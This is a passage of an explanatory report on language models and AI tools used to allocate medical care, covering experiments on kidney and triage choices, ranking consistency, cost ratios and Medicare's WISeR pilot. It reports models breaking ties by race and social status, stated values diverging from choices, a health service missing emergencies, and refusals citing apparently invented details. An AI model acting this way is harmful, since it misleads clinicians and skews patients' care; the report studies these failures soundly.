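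All eight sets of simulations are complete, but the paper leaves the survival figures for a separate publication, which does not appear to be out yet. That publication should show whether other protocols that reassess patients share New York's problem with withdrawals, and how the written rules compare with first come, first served, which doctors in Idaho fell back on.

The study will not settle the argument over individual assessment. The records lack the information needed to apply the latest version of Pittsburgh's rule, which replaces SOFA and lists of illnesses with estimates of each patient's risk of death, or part of Maryland's 2021 revision, so the researchers had to leave both out. The Boston hospitals avoided this problem by having doctors record their forecasts while the patients were still in intensive care. Nobody has yet reported whether the patients those doctors expected to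 die within five years did so, although the first forecasts could be checked from spring 2025.

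## Language models tested as allocators, 2025 to 2026

Researchers could test the ventilator protocols on old records because each protocol stated which factors to count and how much weight to give each. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can answer questions, rank people or choose between them, but it comes with no such statement. In experiments that affected nobody's care, several teams in 2025 and 2026 asked general-purpose models to make the kinds of choices that committees and formulas had made in the pandemic, such as which patient gets a kidney or which homeless household gets priority.

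### Inferring an objective from choices

Anyone who read the Massachusetts table could see that a likely death within five years added 2 points to a patient's score. A language model's priorities can't be read this way, because training distributes them across billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "age" or "prognosis". Asking the model what it values is also unreliable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites a growing literature in which models' stated values differ from their choices.

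Researchers therefore use a model's choices to infer what influenced them. They give the model the same pair of patients many times to see how consistently it picks one, then change a single detail and repeat the test. Suppose a model picks patient A in 50 of 100 runs when both patients are 60, and in 80 of 100 when the prompt makes A 30 years old. In that pairing, making A 30 years younger raised the share of runs in which the model picked A by 30 percentage points. Swapping the order of the patients shows whether their position in the prompt also affected the result.

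This method can detect only the influences that researchers think to vary. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 patient details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and found discriminatory triage, but a detail it did not test might matter more than any of the 32.

Some results concern skill at questions with a right answer, such as which patient later deteriorated, while others concern questions of value, where well-informed people could defend either choice.

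### One kidney, two patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models choices that earlier studies had put to people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, all since superseded. The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, and put each pair to each model 60 times.

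Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

People's answers also differed from one another far more than each model's answers varied. People departed from the majority choice 17.3% of the time. The equivalent figure for the models, apparently measured against each model's own usual answer, ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

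A second experiment used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). The researchers compared the models' choices across all 28 possible pairs with those of 289 people. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, even over someone 40 years younger.

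The models and people differed most in cases where people disagreed with each other. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting. These are differences in values, which patient records cannot resolve.

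Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it in most scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

The paper treats the models' consistency as a flaw because it hides reasonable disagreement. That argument is only partly convincing, since an allocation rule should treat like cases alike. But a rule can also leave close cases to chance, as New York's ventilator protocol did within each colour group. A model that almost never declines to choose lacks that safeguard, so something other than a lottery settles its close cases.

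Further training helped the models predict people's choices, but they still predicted poorly when someone would flip a coin instead of choosing. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four small open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77% of the choices after training, up from 58%. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

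A decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, predicted 78%. A hospital that wants to reproduce a community's choices on three known factors could use the tree and publish it.

### Patients who contributed to their illness

In a similar experiment with newer models, the most common answer was to choose at random. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, who also worked on the kidney paper, tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven could run with or without extended reasoning (step-by-step working before answering), making 19 configurations in total.

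In the main scenario, one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or use drugs but has stopped. People answered the same questions in an earlier study.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

In most of their other answers, the models chose to decide randomly. In a related scenario, they rated patients' responsibility for their habits at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair than people did, with an average unfairness rating of 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning of models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly. In most cases, the reasoning acknowledged the patient's responsibility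 but rejected it as a basis for the decision on grounds of fairness or equal treatment.

Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it gave the kidney to patient B in about 20% of runs, while only 3.2% of people did.

The models also considered what patient B could have known more than people did. When run without reasoning, they chose patient A in 37.4% of runs if B had known the risk and in 12.6% if B had no easy way to find out, while people's answers hardly changed.

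This seems to contradict the finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues reran their question with the phrase "flip a coin" and got the same result, so the wording does not explain the difference. They suggest the scenario does, because the patients were otherwise identical and the habit had no effect on prognosis. The second condition is probably the important one. Some of the earlier pairs also differed only in drinking, but the prompt did not rule out that a heavy drinker would do worse after a transplant, so a model could treat drinking as a sign of prognosis. The models were also newer, which may explain part of the difference.

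The gap between the models and the public is a difference in values, and the models' position is defensible. None of the ventilator rules from New York, Massachusetts and Maryland lowered a patient's priority for a history of smoking or drinking, so on this question the models were closer to the committees that wrote the rules than to the public.

### What settles a tie

Models do not always choose at random between patients with equal claims, especially when the prompt requires a choice. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested the GPT-5 chat model, since superseded, with 30,618 pairs of invented patients on 8 October 2025. According to the prompt, both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but they differed in traits such as race, gender, job and links to the hospital. The model had to pick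 one patient for a scarce service, such as a quick specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme.

The model picked the first patient listed 76.6% of the time. If a hospital listed patients alphabetically, the model would usually choose Adams over Young. The table shows the estimated chance of selection, averaged over both positions. A chance of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

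| Patient described as | Compared with | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Having a large public following | Not publicly known | 33.9% |
| A major donor | A non-donor | 32.0% |
| A friend of a hospital leader | Someone with no connection | 30.6% |
| In a high-status job | In hourly service work | 30.5% |

Hospitals have been known to favour donors and well-connected patients, whereas the model disfavoured them. Some people would defend this as a correction, but a hospital could not lawfully or openly adopt such a rule without justifying it, and nobody had offered a justification here. Critics could find Minnesota's and Utah's race points because the states published them, but the model's preference became visible only after tens of thousands of paid queries.

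The experiment measured how the model broke ties, because the patients were clinically equal and the model could not decline to choose. The percentages do not show that it would pass over a sicker White patient for a healthier Black one. Some details were also relevant to the choice. The prompt had not equalised financial need, and the penalty for a high-status job was greatest when the resource was a financial support package, which an investment banker presumably needs less than a shop worker does.

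### Stigmatising details in emergency records

In October 2026 news outlets reported 221,556 tests in which a stigmatising detail lowered some emergency patients' priority. The tests come from *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team took real records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. It then asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should go first.

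This task had a right answer, unlike the kidney choices, because only one patient in each pair later got worse. Given neutral clinical information, all three models identified that patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the record and counted how often each model switched to the wrong patient.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers tested 18 kinds of detail about the patient. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals, and reversed up to 9.4% of choices. A history of psychiatric emergencies reversed up to 9.5%. Both percentages are worst results, and the models differed widely.

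Stigmatising wording of a detail did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect differences in information rather than tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes a more dangerous situation. Lowering the second patient's priority is a worse error for a model than reacting to a rude word. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions.

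Adding race, language or insurance status to the emergency records caused no consistent harm, although race had strongly affected the GPT-5 chat model's choices. The two studies used different models and different tasks. The emergency records were real and included symptoms and vital signs, while Gandhi and Balas's patients differed only in social details. Together the results suggest that race affects a model's choices most when the model has little other information, though nobody has tested this with one model on both tasks.

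The stigma finding concerns the model's skill, whatever a hospital thinks about frequent visitors. A model meant to identify the patient about to deteriorate does so less well when such a label skews its assessment.

### Rankings that contradict themselves

Choosing between two people is simpler than ranking hundreds, so a common approach is to have a model compare people in pairs and use software to combine the results into a ranked list. This works only if the comparisons are consistent with one another, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can LLMs Rank?*. They used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought housing help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024, plus a sample of 500 emergency department visits.

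The sign of trouble is a circle. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, no list can respect all three judgements. The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), counts these circles:

ζ = 1 − (circles found ÷ the most circles possible)

Suppose the model also puts A, B and C ahead of a fourth household, D. Four households form four groups of three, at most two of which can be circular, so the one circle here gives a ζ of 0.5. With 30 households the maximum is 1,120 circles, and a model that chose at random in every pair would produce about 1,015, for a ζ of about 0.09.

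A separate measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares the lists from two runs. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two lists of four households disagree about one of the six pairs, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical lists give 1 and unrelated lists give about 0.

A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it shuffled the households at random and answered every question from the shuffled list, it would never contradict itself, but its next list would be unrelated to the first.

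The team used three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Llama produced the fewest circles on all four sets of records. Qwen produced the most stable lists from run to run on all four, but also the most circles on three. An agency would therefore have picked Llama if it checked only for circles and Qwen if it checked only for stability.

These models are much weaker than the leading ones, so their results probably overstate how inconsistent a good model would be. The records were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers needed models they could run on their own machine. Housing agencies and hospitals may face the same restriction.

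In the paper, the share of circular groups stayed about the same as the number of households grew, whereas in a standard statistical model it falls. This result is close to automatic, because the smaller sets were random samples of the same comparisons, and a random sample should contain circular groups at roughly the rate of the whole. The finding is still useful because an agency can estimate ζ from 30 households, which takes 435 comparisons, before making the 52,650 needed to compare all 325 single adults.

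If a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, their final order is arbitrary because it depends on how the software breaks the circle. A family further down the list could not get a meaningful explanation. Even a perfect result on both measures would not make a ranking fair or accurate, since a model that sorted households alphabetically would achieve it.

Comparing models with real decisions is a harder test. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models' priorities for homeless households with two official scoring methods, and examined how well each predicted the help that caseworkers gave. Pokharel and colleagues report that in earlier work on social services, models could engage with the task but made inconsistent and unreliable paired judgements.

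### The price of a missed emergency

The clearest method for separating a model's values from its skill comes from emergency triage. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had failed to send many emergency patients to hospital. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, put its failure rate at 51.6% of true emergencies. The service might have failed to recognise the emergencies, or it might have recognised them but been too reluctant to send patients to hospital.

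To tell these apart, the researchers put two questions to each model in separate conversations. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and the other asked for a recommendation. Comparing the answers across many cases shows how high the probability has to be before the model refers someone. That threshold implies a cost ratio, the number of unnecessary referrals the model in effect accepts to avoid one missed emergency:

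threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + cost ratio)

A model that refers everyone with more than a 9% chance of an emergency acts as if a missed emergency were 10 times as bad as a wasted trip, while a 50% threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. England's officials made the same kind of judgement when they accepted that the shielding list would include many people who did not need to be on it.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, each at three levels of reasoning. The four models in the main comparison separated emergencies from other cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on GPT-5 mini, caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. The other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients. Yamin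 and colleagues conclude that the models differed much more in their priorities than in their diagnostic ability.

The 64 emergencies in the main test provide less evidence for that conclusion than 64 unrelated cases would. The original study made 16 variants of each case by changing details such as race and sex, so the 64 seem to come from only four distinct emergencies. A service that misjudged two of those four would miss half of the 64. A larger set with 640 emergencies, including many that doctors had found borderline, gave AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94, which are still good and a safer basis for the argument.

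At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5 mini's probability estimates should have allowed, so priorities explain only part of the failure. The researchers could not examine the service itself because the version in the original test was no longer available and its instructions were secret.

The accuracy of a recovered cost ratio depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. For example, if a model assigns a 10% chance of needing emergency care to patients who need it half the time, and refers everyone at 10% or above, its ratio looks like a cautious 9 to 1 but is 1 to 1 when calculated from how often those patients actually need emergency care.

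### Stating the objective in the prompt

The obvious way to correct a model's default priorities is to state the right ones. Yamin and colleagues did this in ordinary language, telling each model how many times more or less serious a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek models did so only with reasoning switched on; without it, the ratio barely affected their decisions. The two Claude models shifted in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but not far enough, particularly at the extremes. With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5 mini caught about 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, without making more unnecessary referrals.

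So stating the objective works well when a capable model faces a single trade-off, but it does less to counter unintended influences. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a large study of how models treat patients of different race, income and housing status, and notes that some prompts reduce the bias without removing it. Stating a cost ratio would also not help if stigmatising details distort the model's estimate of the patient's risk.

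Yamin and colleagues also describe a way to keep the objective out of the model. Clinicians review a modest number of local cases and choose a cost ratio, and software finds the threshold that best achieves it. The model supplies only a probability, and the software applies the threshold. This is partly a return to the written rule, because anyone can read the threshold and object to it. Choosing the threshold from reviewed cases also compensates for some of the miscalibration, but the probability remains as opaque as before.

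*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) tried to reproduce the debates of real committees, which had to settle more than one trade-off. The experiment had OpenAI's o3, since superseded, play characters including a disability rights advocate, an intensive care nurse and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. Six of these characters debated how an English health system should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients, then voted on four possible rules. In a second debate, a legal adviser and a philosopher of duty replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

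Both panels chose the same rule, which ranked patients by prognosis and settled ties for the last ventilator with a lottery weighted towards health workers and people from deprived areas. The four characters who took part in both debates changed their final positions, which Zohny attributes to the new members' arguments about legal risk and public trust. Each panel debated only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the change equally well. Repeating each debate 50 times would distinguish between these explanations.

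In the exercise, a model generates arguments about a rule, and the rule determines the choice of patients. People can read the result before anyone applies it.

### Newer models and changing defaults

Nearly all the models tested in these experiments now have successors, even GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were recent when Yamin and colleagues tested them. Findings about the models' skill are more likely than the other findings to become outdated. In 2024, GPT-4 already picked the more severely ill of two emergency patients 88% of the time, compared with 86% for physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?* Circular rankings from models as small as Llama 3 8B are weak evidence about today's leading models.

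Differences in values need not shrink in the same way. Extended reasoning brought most models' judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but if anything it moved their allocations further away. Yamin and colleagues found that default cost ratios varied between models, and between reasoning settings of the same model, in ways clinicians could not have predicted. A hospital that upgraded its model or reduced its reasoning to save money could therefore change its allocation rule without anyone deciding to.

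Gandhi and Balas used the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version. A hospital using that alias could therefore get a different model without changing its own software, whereas Massachusetts had to publish a new document to change its points.

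## AI in working decisions about who gets care, 2025 to 2026

Outside such experiments, some American hospitals were using AI by 2026 to help sort emergency patients, and Medicare was paying companies that used it to review requests for treatment. These systems differ in how much authority they have over who gets care. One way to compare them is to look at what happens if nobody acts on the software's result.

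| Level of authority | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | There is no decision until a person makes one | A tool that suggests to a nurse how urgent a patient is |
| Ranks, and a person may override | The result stands unless staff change it | England's run of QCovid, which put people on the shielding list until a doctor took them off |
| Decides, subject to appeal | The result stands unless the patient or the patient's doctor challenges it | A Medicare contractor's refusal to approve a treatment, if its clinicians only confirm what the software found |

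Software's level of control over a decision can be higher in practice than on paper. If a clinician signs every refusal the software proposes, the software in effect decides.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031. It applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization (approval before treatment), while private insurers routinely do, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicare, chose one company in each state to review 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes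 for wounds.

CMS also chose the objective, which its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes as reducing fraud, waste and care of little value to patients. The companies apply Medicare's existing coverage rules and cannot write their own. CMS tried to pick treatments that are not urgent, so that a delay would do less harm. Unlike a ventilator protocol, WISeR does not divide a fixed supply, so a refusal saves Medicare money without freeing a treatment for someone else.

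The aim had some basis, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026, reprinted by Local News Matters). However, a simpler rule may deal with most of that problem. On the day WISeR started, CMS also set a flat price for skin substitutes of $127.14 per square centimetre, which should cut spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

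### The companies' pay

CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when a refusal stands. CMS takes Medicare's average payment for that kind of claim over the previous 12 months, subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and gives the company a share of the remainder. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant, suggested to Think Global Health that this share could be 20%.

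Suppose the average payment for a procedure is $5,000, Medicare used to refuse 3% of such claims, and Mehta's 20% is right.

| What happens to one request | What the company earns |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 |
| It refuses, and the refusal stands | $970 |
| It refuses, then approves when the doctor resubmits | $0 |
| It refuses, the patient has the treatment anyway and the claim succeeds on appeal | $970, which CMS takes back |
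| It refuses, the refusal stands, and the company has a very low quality score | $873 |

The figure in the last row comes from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The records show that low scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%. CMS can also audit companies, withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot.

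Taking back the money deters wrongful refusals only if people challenge them. Limited figures from other insurers, cited in The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*, suggest that people appeal about 7% of refusals and win two-thirds of those. At those rates, a company that wrongly refused 100 of the requests in the example would lose payment for about five and keep about $92,000. The company's real risk is probably greater, because WISeR also lets doctors resubmit a request.

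The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims have no such incentive, because CMS covers the cost of each review whatever they decide.

### Signing and challenging a refusal

Software may approve a request with no person involved, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma. Jeremy Friese, who runs it, told the public radio station KGOU (2026) that the company's AI cannot deny care and that a specialised clinician always "will make that final call".

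After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another doctor. Some doctors reported waiting on the phone for up to 90 minutes for this discussion, according to a letter from House Democrats to CMS (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

A formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. Before treatment, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare is unlikely to pay. A patient who cannot risk the bill therefore cannot formally appeal and can only have the request resubmitted. Those who do appeal can dispute whether the treatment was necessary, whereas ventilator patients in Massachusetts could dispute only errors in their scores.

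Doctors can skip the request and send in a claim, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Doctors with a good approval record can be exempt from most of these requests and reviews. CMS's design proposed a threshold of 90% of requests approved, while Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a page by the Washington contractor, gives the threshold as 80%.

### The first months of WISeR

Approval rates seem to have varied widely between states. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a doctor's review. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cautions that these figures cover a short period in one state. In Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF's account of the records. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests.

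The share of requests that Humata approves immediately in Oklahoma is unclear. Friese told Think Global Health that it is 88%, but in Tahir's article the 88% applies only to cases in which the clinical data support approval. The share of all requests would then be lower.

Private Medicare plans refused 12% of requests in 2025, Medicaid plans 14% and insurers on the public marketplaces 18%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. WISeR's 16% refusal rate in Texas after review is within that range. A higher rate would not prove that WISeR's reviewers were too strict, because CMS chose treatments it already suspected were overused. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how many refusals were correct, and House Democrats complained in June that CMS had not released comprehensive data.

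The evidence of delay is much stronger. CMS's target was an answer within three days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections in April, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report*. One request in the records EFF obtained had waited 83 days. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer in Tahir's article, spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection because he didn't learn he needed approval until he arrived at the clinic.

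Some refusals also contained strange mistakes. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. Doctors suspect that the AI produced false details like this. Friese said he had not heard of any such cases, and a hurried human reviewer could misread a file in the same way.

CMS knew of many of these problems. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions", and it threatened to withhold pay from Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, which had missed two deadlines for its portal. The New Jersey and Arizona companies replied that they had fixed most of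 the faults, and Arizona's blamed technical problems that did not affect clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The government's public replies were more general. Abe Sutton, who leads the CMS centre running the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He also said that a backlog of payments in Arizona was being cleared. A CMS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that companies that performed poorly would face corrective action. The letters support the claim about corrective action, but the public saw them only because of EFF's lawsuit.

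### A triage tool that advises nurses

A tool for emergency departments has much less authority and better evidence behind it. Nurses sort arriving patients into levels of urgency, but the middle level mixes people who can safely wait with people who need treatment quickly. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied software that suggests a level for each patient. The software is not a language model, and its recommendation appears on the nurse's screen, according to JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* The nurse still assigns the level and can overrule any suggestion.

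The study covered about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments. After the tool was introduced, nurses correctly identified 83.1% of critically ill patients, up from 78.8%, according to iatroX, a medical blog. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, because simply rating more people as urgent would have identified more critically ill patients but probably slowed the departments down.

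This kind of comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a staffing change at about the same time. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest. Taylor co-wrote a later economic study of the tool (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*) with Levin and Steinhart, who work for Danaher, which owns the tool's manufacturer. An independent trial that randomly assigned shifts to use the tool or not would settle most of these doubts.

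### Discrimination law and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that HHS runs or that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS regulation applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers paper scores as well as software, so a ventilator protocol based on SOFA would count. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find any tools they use that take a protected trait, such as race or age, as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's protections for gender identity, but the duties on tools otherwise appear to have stayed in force into 2026.

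The duty to search for risky tools has a large gap because it doesn't cover tools that produce racial disparities without using race or ethnicity as an input. An American hospital using QCovid would have to examine it because it used ethnicity. The spending algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 put sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones, but the search would have missed it because it didn't use race. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the disparity.

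It is also uncertain how far the regulation applies to WISeR. HHS said in 2024 that the regulation did not cover tools for billing or for detecting fraud, waste and abuse, and CMS describes WISeR partly in those terms. But a decision that an injection is medically unnecessary directly affects a patient's care, which is a good argument that the regulation applies.

### Arguments for delegation

The first argument for giving AI more authority is its accuracy. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical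 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study of nearly 50,000 real visits in which a model forecast who would need admission. Adding the predictions of more than 500 nurses did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate.

Opponents can accept all of this and object that a diagnosis does not determine who should get treatment. For example, the language models that separated emergencies from other cases almost equally well still differed in how readily they sent patients to hospital. Accuracy matters most where people already agree on the goal. In an emergency department, almost everyone agrees that the patient about to deteriorate should go first, so they would consider a tool that finds that patient more often an improvement.

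Software can also be more consistent than people, since it applies the same criteria to the last request of the day as to the first. The doctors who chose among dialysis patients in 2020 could not guarantee that consistency. But different systems may not be consistent with each other. WISeR's six companies work from Medicare's coverage rules, yet requests seem to have been much more likely to be approved in Texas than in Washington. Differences in local rules and in the mix of requests may explain part of the gap.

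The evidence that AI speeds up care is mixed. Emergency patients reached a care area sooner with the tool, and automatic approvals under the WISeR pilot can be immediate. The pilot's long delays came largely from unfinished portals, unsent letters and missing tracking numbers, so its supporters can reasonably argue that a better-organised version would be faster. But most of the treatments it covers needed no approval before the pilot.

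A better argument for delegation is that an agency can test software before using it. It could run a system on last year's requests and count the refusals by state, illness and race. Doing the same with hundreds of human reviewers would be slow and expensive. But agencies in a hurry skip the test, as Stanford did with its vaccine list. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software and would approve every request until the missing parts were ready, but CMS kept to its start date.

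### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Requiring a person's signature protects patients only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. People often accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Doctors who could override the spending algorithm did little better than random selection at choosing patients.

The Texas figures are weak evidence that WISeR's reviewers did not simply defer to the software. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and reviewing doctors then approved 22 of those, or 58%. But the software may have passed those requests to a person without recommending refusal, and some treating doctors may have supplied missing records in the meantime. CMS could test for deference directly by mixing in requests that the software has wrongly marked for refusal and counting how many the reviewers correctly approve.

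Deferring to a tool is sensible if the tool is usually right. *Implementing AI Triage in Your ED*, a guide by a company that sells medical AI, says that nurses who agreed with the AI's triage recommendations more often did better than nurses who often disagreed. The first group also did better than the AI alone, so their overrides must have helped on balance. The guide is marketing material, and good nurses may agree with a good tool simply because both are right. If the finding holds, it supports keeping nurses in triage decisions but not encouraging them to disagree for the sake of it.

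A triage nurse also gains nothing from either answer. Clinicians who review refusals under WISeR, however, work for companies or their partners, which earn money when a refusal stands. Agreeing with the software is easier for these clinicians and more profitable for their employers.

### Control of the objective

The purpose of an allocation system is a political choice, and opponents of WISeR say that CMS made that choice without Congress. In May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, agreed in part. Its *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) concluded that the notice creating the pilot was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. HHS had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal. A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban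 on funding the pilot in June, but that bill stalled, and a temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December.

The best reply is that officials can keep control of the objective and delegate only its application. WISeR was meant to work this way, with companies applying existing coverage rules that they cannot change. But the payment formula gave the companies a second objective, refusing claims, which is in none of those rules. CMS could remove that objective by paying a fixed fee per review. The discretion in a phrase such as "medically necessary" would be harder to remove, because whoever applies the phrase partly decides what it means.

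### Recourse and responsibility

A more practical objection is that doctors and patients have little recourse against a denial. A doctor may have to resubmit several times for one patient, who meanwhile waits in pain or gives up. Defenders of WISeR can answer that its treatments are not urgent, so most mistakes can be corrected, which was seldom true of mistakes in allocating ventilators. That answer depends on the list of treatments staying the same. In a June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF, CMS considered adding air ambulances and cancer treatment in later years. Sutton said in 2026 that CMS was not then considering any changes to the list.

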